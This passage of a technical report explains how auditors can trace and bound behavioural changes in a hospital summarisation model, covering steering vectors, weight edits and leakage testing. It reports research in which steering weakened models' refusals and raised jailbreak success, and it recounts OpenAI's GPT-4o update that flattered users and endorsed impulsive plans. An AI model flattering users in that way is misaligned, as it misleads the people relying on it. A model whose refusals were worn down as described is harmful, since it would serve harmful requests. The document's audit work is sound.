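Suppose the hospital finds that summaries of long notes have become 25% shorter, and the company says it has changed nothing. The hospital can establish the difference by submitting the same notes again and comparing the results with saved summaries from version 1.0, but it can't tell from this comparison which component of the service caused the difference.

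A reference model narrows the possibilities. If version 1.0 still produces long summaries with its certified prompt and settings, something in the live service differs from the certified configuration. To find out what, the auditor needs the components now in use and permission to swap them into the reference copy one at a time. The results might look like this:

| Configuration of the reference copy | Average length of a summary |
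|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 280 words |
| With the live system prompt | 279 words |
| With the live sampler settings | 282 words |
| With the live weights | 280 words |
| With a steering vector found in the serving code | 211 words |
| Live service, for comparison | 210 words |

This would be good evidence that the vector caused the change. The auditor should also test the components in combination, since two of them might have an effect only together. The comparison also assumes that the company handed over everything that affects the output. If it had withheld the vector, none of the swaps would reproduce the shorter summaries, and the auditor would know only that a component was missing.

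Sometimes more than one component can reproduce the change. A prompt that asks for brief summaries, for example, might also lower the average to about 211 words. The auditor then needs evidence of what ran, such as an attestation covering the steering settings and the prompt. Re-running logged requests could help if the two candidates produce different wording, but not if their outputs are identical.

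## Measuring whether a change stayed within its declared scope

An auditor can confirm that version 1.1 of the hospital summariser contains exactly the declared vector and edit, and still not know whether its summaries now leave out allergies. Even a correct record describes only what the company did to the model, so someone has to compare summaries from the two versions to find out how the change affected them.

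### Side effects of steering

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random directions to the residual stream of several open models. Steering the models this way raised their rate of compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. Averaged over 1,000 directions and 100 requests, the rate was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B.

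These were strong interventions. The vector added to Llama was three-quarters as long as the model's average activation, but Llama's score on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by less than 1%. A company that checked only general ability would therefore have found nothing wrong.

The researchers also steered Llama with 1,000 features that each correspond to a recognisable concept, and the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was again 4.6%. Of these features, 817, including some with harmless labels such as "brand identity", made the model comply with at least one harmful request. No feature worked on more than 35 of the 100 requests, and a feature's success in one category of harm was a poor predictor of its success in others.

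A short safety test can miss a problem like this. If a vector makes a model comply with 4.6% of harmful requests, a tester who tries ten at random will see only refusals 62% of the time. The tester needs about 64 requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) audited steering vectors computed in the usual way, from contrasting examples. Depending on the behaviour a vector targeted, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) by as much as 57% or lowered it by as much as 50%. They attribute this to overlap between the steering vectors and the directions that represent refusal.

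An auditor could screen a vector by measuring its angle to the refusal direction, but a vector that passes this check could still weaken refusals. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful features and a known refusal direction. The result that points to overlap as an explanation concerns a different kind of vector, so both results may be right.

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) gives a further reason to distrust angles. It measures how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in three open models. Side effects were widespread and often asymmetric. For example, steering behaviour A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A. Similarity between two vectors is symmetric, so it can't account for this difference, and it explained at most 23% of the side effects. The study's forecasting method predicted many side effects before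 anyone steered the model. A company could use such forecasts to decide what to test first.

### Ways to keep side effects small

Some of the damage comes from steering every token with the same strength. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared uniform steering with two selective methods in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told the models to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion.

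Their most careful method measures ρ, how far a token's activation already lies along the steering direction. If ρ is below a threshold m, the method adds 2α(m − ρ) times the direction to the activation. Otherwise it does nothing. With α = 1 and m = 2, a token at 1.5 moves to 2.5, a token at −1 moves to 5, and a token at 3 does not move.

All three methods largely restored the desired trait. Uniform steering lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and made the models repeat themselves more in long conversations. The method above preserved ability best. The other selective method did nearly as well, but it reduced ability when steering Llama towards honesty because many ordinary tokens fell near or below the threshold and the method steered them unnecessarily.

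*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) describes another approach, which finds the intervention that disturbs activations least while steering by a required amount in a given direction. The method uses statistics on how activations normally vary, much as ROME does for weight edits.

These studies are good evidence that careful design reduces side effects, but they don't show that a particular vector is safe, because every test covers a limited set of abilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) warns that a fixed steering setting can satisfy every benchmark chosen to protect a model's abilities and still damage abilities those benchmarks don't cover. A maker that tunes its vector until the chosen tests pass therefore learns little about the vector's effect on other abilities.

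### Declaring a scope before making the change

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to guess which abilities might suffer. The developer says in advance where a change is supposed to act, and the test looks for changed decisions everywhere else. They call the declared region a change envelope. The procedure has four steps:

1. Before training the new version, the developer writes down which inputs the change may affect. This can be a fixed rule, or a description that a specified language model applies to each input.
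2. The developer publishes a hash of that specification, so nobody can redraw the region later.
3. After training, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same real requests.
4. The operator counts how often the two versions decide differently on requests outside the region. This share is the leakage.

The requests need no labels, because the test asks only whether the two decisions match. Nobody has to know which decision is right.

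Without the hash, a developer could define the region afterwards to include whatever had changed and report zero leakage. A developer could also declare that the change may affect everything, so the result has to be reported with the size of the region.

The obvious alternative is to limit how many decisions may change in total. Let m be the share of requests inside the declared region, λᵢₙ the share of decisions that change inside it, and λ the leakage. The total share of changed decisions is then

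φ = mλᵢₙ + (1 − m)λ

One update in the study trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical questions. Medical questions made up 18.4% of the requests, and the update changed 22.1% of decisions on them and 9.9% on all other requests. So φ = 0.184 × 22.1% + 0.816 × 9.9%, or about 12.1%.

If the update had changed nothing outside medicine, φ would still have been 4.1%. A 2% limit on total change would therefore reject that update for its intended changes alone. A 5% limit would accept it, but would also accept an update that changed no decisions in medicine and 6.1% of decisions elsewhere.

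Accuracy scores don't solve the problem either. On questions outside medicine, the same update switched 7.7% of decisions between right and wrong, but accuracy rose by only 1.1 percentage points because the gains and losses mostly cancelled out.

### How far ordinary updates leak

Usama and Qadir assembled 34,136 multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven domains, and counted the option letter a model ranked highest as its decision. They trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters in several ways, including LoRA, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Three of the LoRA updates were based on the kinds of requests a company might make: adapt the model to medicine, adapt it to law, or follow a new policy of filing science and technology news under business.

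Only about 7% to 36% of the decisions changed by these updates were inside the declared scope. The table shows one run of each. The last column gives the leakage after anchoring, the remedy described below.

| Model and update | Requests in scope | Changed decisions that were in scope | Leakage | Leakage with anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 18.4% | 33.5% | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, legal | 11.1% | 24.0% | 9.5% | 2.2% |
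| Qwen2.5 7B, policy | 8.9% | 9.7% | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 18.4% | 25.2% | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal | 11.1% | 22.3% | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, policy | 8.9% | 7.6% | 30.5% | 2.7% |

The policy update leaked most because the models had partly learned to choose the letter C rather than the category "Business". In the training questions, "Business" was always option C and "Science/Technology" was always option D. Over 80% of the decisions that changed outside news classification switched to C. Shuffling the options during training cut Qwen's leakage to 7.9%. A company that tested only news articles would have concluded that the original update worked.

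Refusal behaviour changed less. On 720 unsafe prompts, the medical updates changed whether the model refused in 1.4% to 2.1% of cases, compared with 0.3% to 1.0% when the unchanged models were rerun.

An update's stated purpose was almost useless for predicting where it would change behaviour outside its declared scope. For the medical and legal updates, a better predictor was the margin between the old model's scores for its answer and the runner-up. An auditor of the summariser could therefore start with notes where version 1.0 gave two options, such as two drug names, almost equal scores.

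### Anchoring the new version to the old one

Across 256 trained variants, leakage closely followed one quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions on requests outside the scope. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, and is zero if they are identical. Usama and Qadir prove that a decision can change only if

KL ≥ g²/2

where g is the gap between the old model's probabilities for its first and second choices. If the old model gave option A 55% and option B 35%, g is 0.2, so the divergence has to reach at least 0.02 before the answer can change.

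Anchoring adds this divergence to the training loss. At each step, the developer also shows the model some unlabelled requests from outside the scope and penalises it for departing from the old version's probabilities. In the table, anchoring cut leakage by a factor of about three to fourteen, though part of the policy improvement came from removing the preference for option C.

No ordinary LoRA update could be certified at 5% leakage. With anchoring, all six could be certified after 200 to 1,750 requests, although the Llama medical update needed a stronger penalty than the one in the table. The certificates remained valid on held-out questions. When the models wrote out their answers in full, five of the six passed the main test again and the sixth narrowly failed.

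On a larger set of medical questions, anchored training improved Qwen's accuracy by only 1.5 to 2.2 points, compared with 2.8 for ordinary training. Anchoring also failed to bring Mistral 7B reliably below the limit. The penalty has to use requests in the same format as the real ones, and general chat text barely helped.

### Two knowledge editors, and no test of steering

The study includes MEMIT and AlphaEdit, two of the weight-editing methods from earlier sections. The researchers used each to insert 400 false facts in one batch, and measured success by how often the model then chose the new answer to a reworded question. Neighbour questions ask about the same kind of fact for other subjects.

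| Model and editor | Gain in new answers | Leakage | Neighbour questions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, MEMIT | 56.0 points | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 56.8 points | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT | 69.1 points | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MEMIT with more weight on preserving other knowledge | 73.4 points | 7.7% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaEdit | 62.5 points | 18.2% | 23.3% |

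Both editors met the 5% limit on Qwen, but neither did on Llama. AlphaEdit leaked more than MEMIT on both models, even though its designers meant it to protect other knowledge better. The summariser's drug-name edit changes one fact instead of 400, so it would probably leak less, but the study didn't test single edits or ROME.

An average can also hide severe damage to a small group of questions. When the researchers used an anchored LoRA to teach Qwen the same false facts, total leakage was only 5.3%, but the update changed the answers to 89.4% of the neighbour questions, which made up 3.6% of the requests. In the summariser, the neighbours of the renamed drug are other drugs. An edit that made the model confuse a few similar drugs could easily pass a test averaged over all notes, so the company should test notes about those drugs separately.

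Usama and Qadir's procedure compares only decisions, so in principle it works for any kind of change, including a steering vector. But they did not test activation steering, and their figures don't show how much a typical steering vector leaks or whether one could receive a certificate. Also, because anchoring is a training method, a company can't apply it directly to a vector that it computes by subtracting two averages.

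### How many requests the test needs

Suppose an auditor wants to show with 95% confidence that leakage is at most 5%, and finds no changed decisions. If the true leakage were 5%, the chance of seeing none in n random requests from outside the scope would be 0.95ⁿ. The auditor needs that chance to be no more than 5%:

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

The smallest n that satisfies this is 59. The auditor must choose that number in advance and look at the result once.

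Operators like to watch a test as it runs and stop when the result looks good enough, which makes false passes much more common. In one simulation, Usama and Qadir rechecked an ordinary 95% bound after every five requests and wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly at the limit, when the error rate should have been 5%.

Their main test stays valid however often the operator looks. When no decision has changed, it passes the update once

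(n + 1) × 0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which first happens at n = 158. Most of the extra requests pay for flexibility, because this test lets the operator read off an upper bound on leakage without choosing a limit beforehand. The paper's other test fixes the limit in advance, still allows continuous monitoring, and needs at most 72 requests.

All these figures assume that no decision changes, but some decisions may change even when the model has not. A model's answers vary slightly with how the server groups requests, and this variation sets the numerical floor. For Qwen2.5 7B, regrouping the requests changed 0.71% of the multiple-choice decisions. At that rate, an unchanged model has only a 66% chance of answering 59 requests with no changed decisions, and a 32% chance for 158 requests.

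An auditor therefore shouldn't insist on zero changes. A fixed test that permits one change needs 93 requests, again chosen in advance. The sequential tests handle occasional changes automatically by using more requests, which is one reason the real updates needed 200 to 1,750. Another is that the researchers had made the tests stricter to allow for choosing among several candidate updates.

### Why open-ended chat could not be certified

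The numerical floor rises as answers get longer. It was 0.4% to 1.2% for multiple-choice decisions, depending on the model, and 4.0% to 6.8% for the final answers to mathematics problems that two of the models solved step by step. In open-ended chat, one different word early in a reply can change the rest of it. Rerunning the unchanged models with different grouping altered the substance of 11.4% of Llama's replies and 21.4% of Qwen's.

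No update can show leakage below 5% when the old model's own replies differ from each other this often. Anchoring still cut Qwen's rate of changed replies from 40–45% to 23–25%, close to its floor, but none of the updates could be certified, even at a 10% limit. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model judged whether the substance had changed, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against people's.

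The summariser writes open-ended text, so comparing whole summaries would have the same problem. The company could instead extract decisions from each summary, such as whether it lists a penicillin allergy or what dose it gives. Usama and Qadir suggest this kind of approach for future work, along with serving software whose results don't depend on how it groups requests. The company would first have to measure the floor for each decision by running version 1.0 against itself.

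### The GPT-4o rollback

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulsive plans, and OpenAI began to reverse the update on 28 April. The change came from further training, not a steering vector or a targeted edit, but the release tests failed in a way that could happen with either.

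OpenAI explained the failure publicly on 2 May. Its standard evaluations had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It decided to launch because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

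The company also thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same risk is a reason to test the summariser's vector and edit together.

Comparing the old and new models' decisions might have caught the change earlier, but only if OpenAI had chosen the right decisions. Whole replies vary too much to compare. A test that recorded whether each reply supported the user's plan would have shown a rise in agreement on ordinary requests, without a set of sycophancy questions, but someone would still have had to think of recording agreement.

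### What a change plan could borrow

The summariser's maker could add a declared scope and a leakage limit to each entry in its predetermined change control plan. As the brevity vector example shows, the maker should define the scope by type of decision as well as type of note.

If the declared scope were "notes of more than 1,500 words", leakage would be close to zero as long as the trigger worked, because the vector would not affect other notes. The test would then miss the main danger, that a shorter summary of a long note omits an allergy. The company should declare that the vector may change the length of those summaries but not the allergies, drugs or doses they report. Every note is then out of scope for an allergy decision, so m is zero and the limit on leakage becomes a limit on total change.

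The two entries might read as follows. The limits are illustrative.

| | Brevity vector | Drug-name edit |
|---|---|---|
| May change | Length and wording of summaries of notes over 1,500 words | Brand name of one drug |
| Must not change | Allergies, drugs and doses, in any summary | Names of other drugs, and all allergies and doses |
| Groups to test separately | Notes that record an allergy; notes just over 1,500 words | Notes about drugs with similar names or uses |
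| Leakage limit | 0.5% in each group | 0.5% in each group |
| Before the test | Run version 1.0 against itself to measure the floor | The same |

A 5% limit would be far too loose here, because hospitals that summarise 10,000 long notes a day could have 500 changed allergy decisions daily and still be within it. With a 0.5% limit, a fixed test that finds no changes needs 598 notes in each group, and the paper's main test needs 2,127. The limit also has to stay above the numerical floor, or version 1.0 itself would fail.

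The company would still need clinicians to check some of the differences. Leakage counts every change as a fault, including one where version 1.1 reports an allergy that version 1.0 missed. It also doesn't measure whether the intended change was an improvement.

Committing to a scope by hash could help most with the broader entry, which covers any future change of brand name and which FDA might otherwise find too open-ended. The plan could require the company to publish the hash of a specific scope before it computes each edit, and to pass the leakage test for that scope before release. FDA would approve the procedure once, and an inspector could later check every edit against its declared scope.

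The plan should also limit total leakage across several releases. Usama and Qadir prove that the share of decisions changed outside all the declared scopes is at most the sum of the individual updates' leakages. In their longest test, four consecutive ordinary updates changed 19.0% of such decisions on Qwen and 41.1% on Llama, compared with 4.3% and 5.8% for anchored updates. Ten releases that each reached a 0.5% limit could together change up to 5% of the summariser's allergy decisions, so the company should compare each new version with version 1.0 as well as with the previous version.
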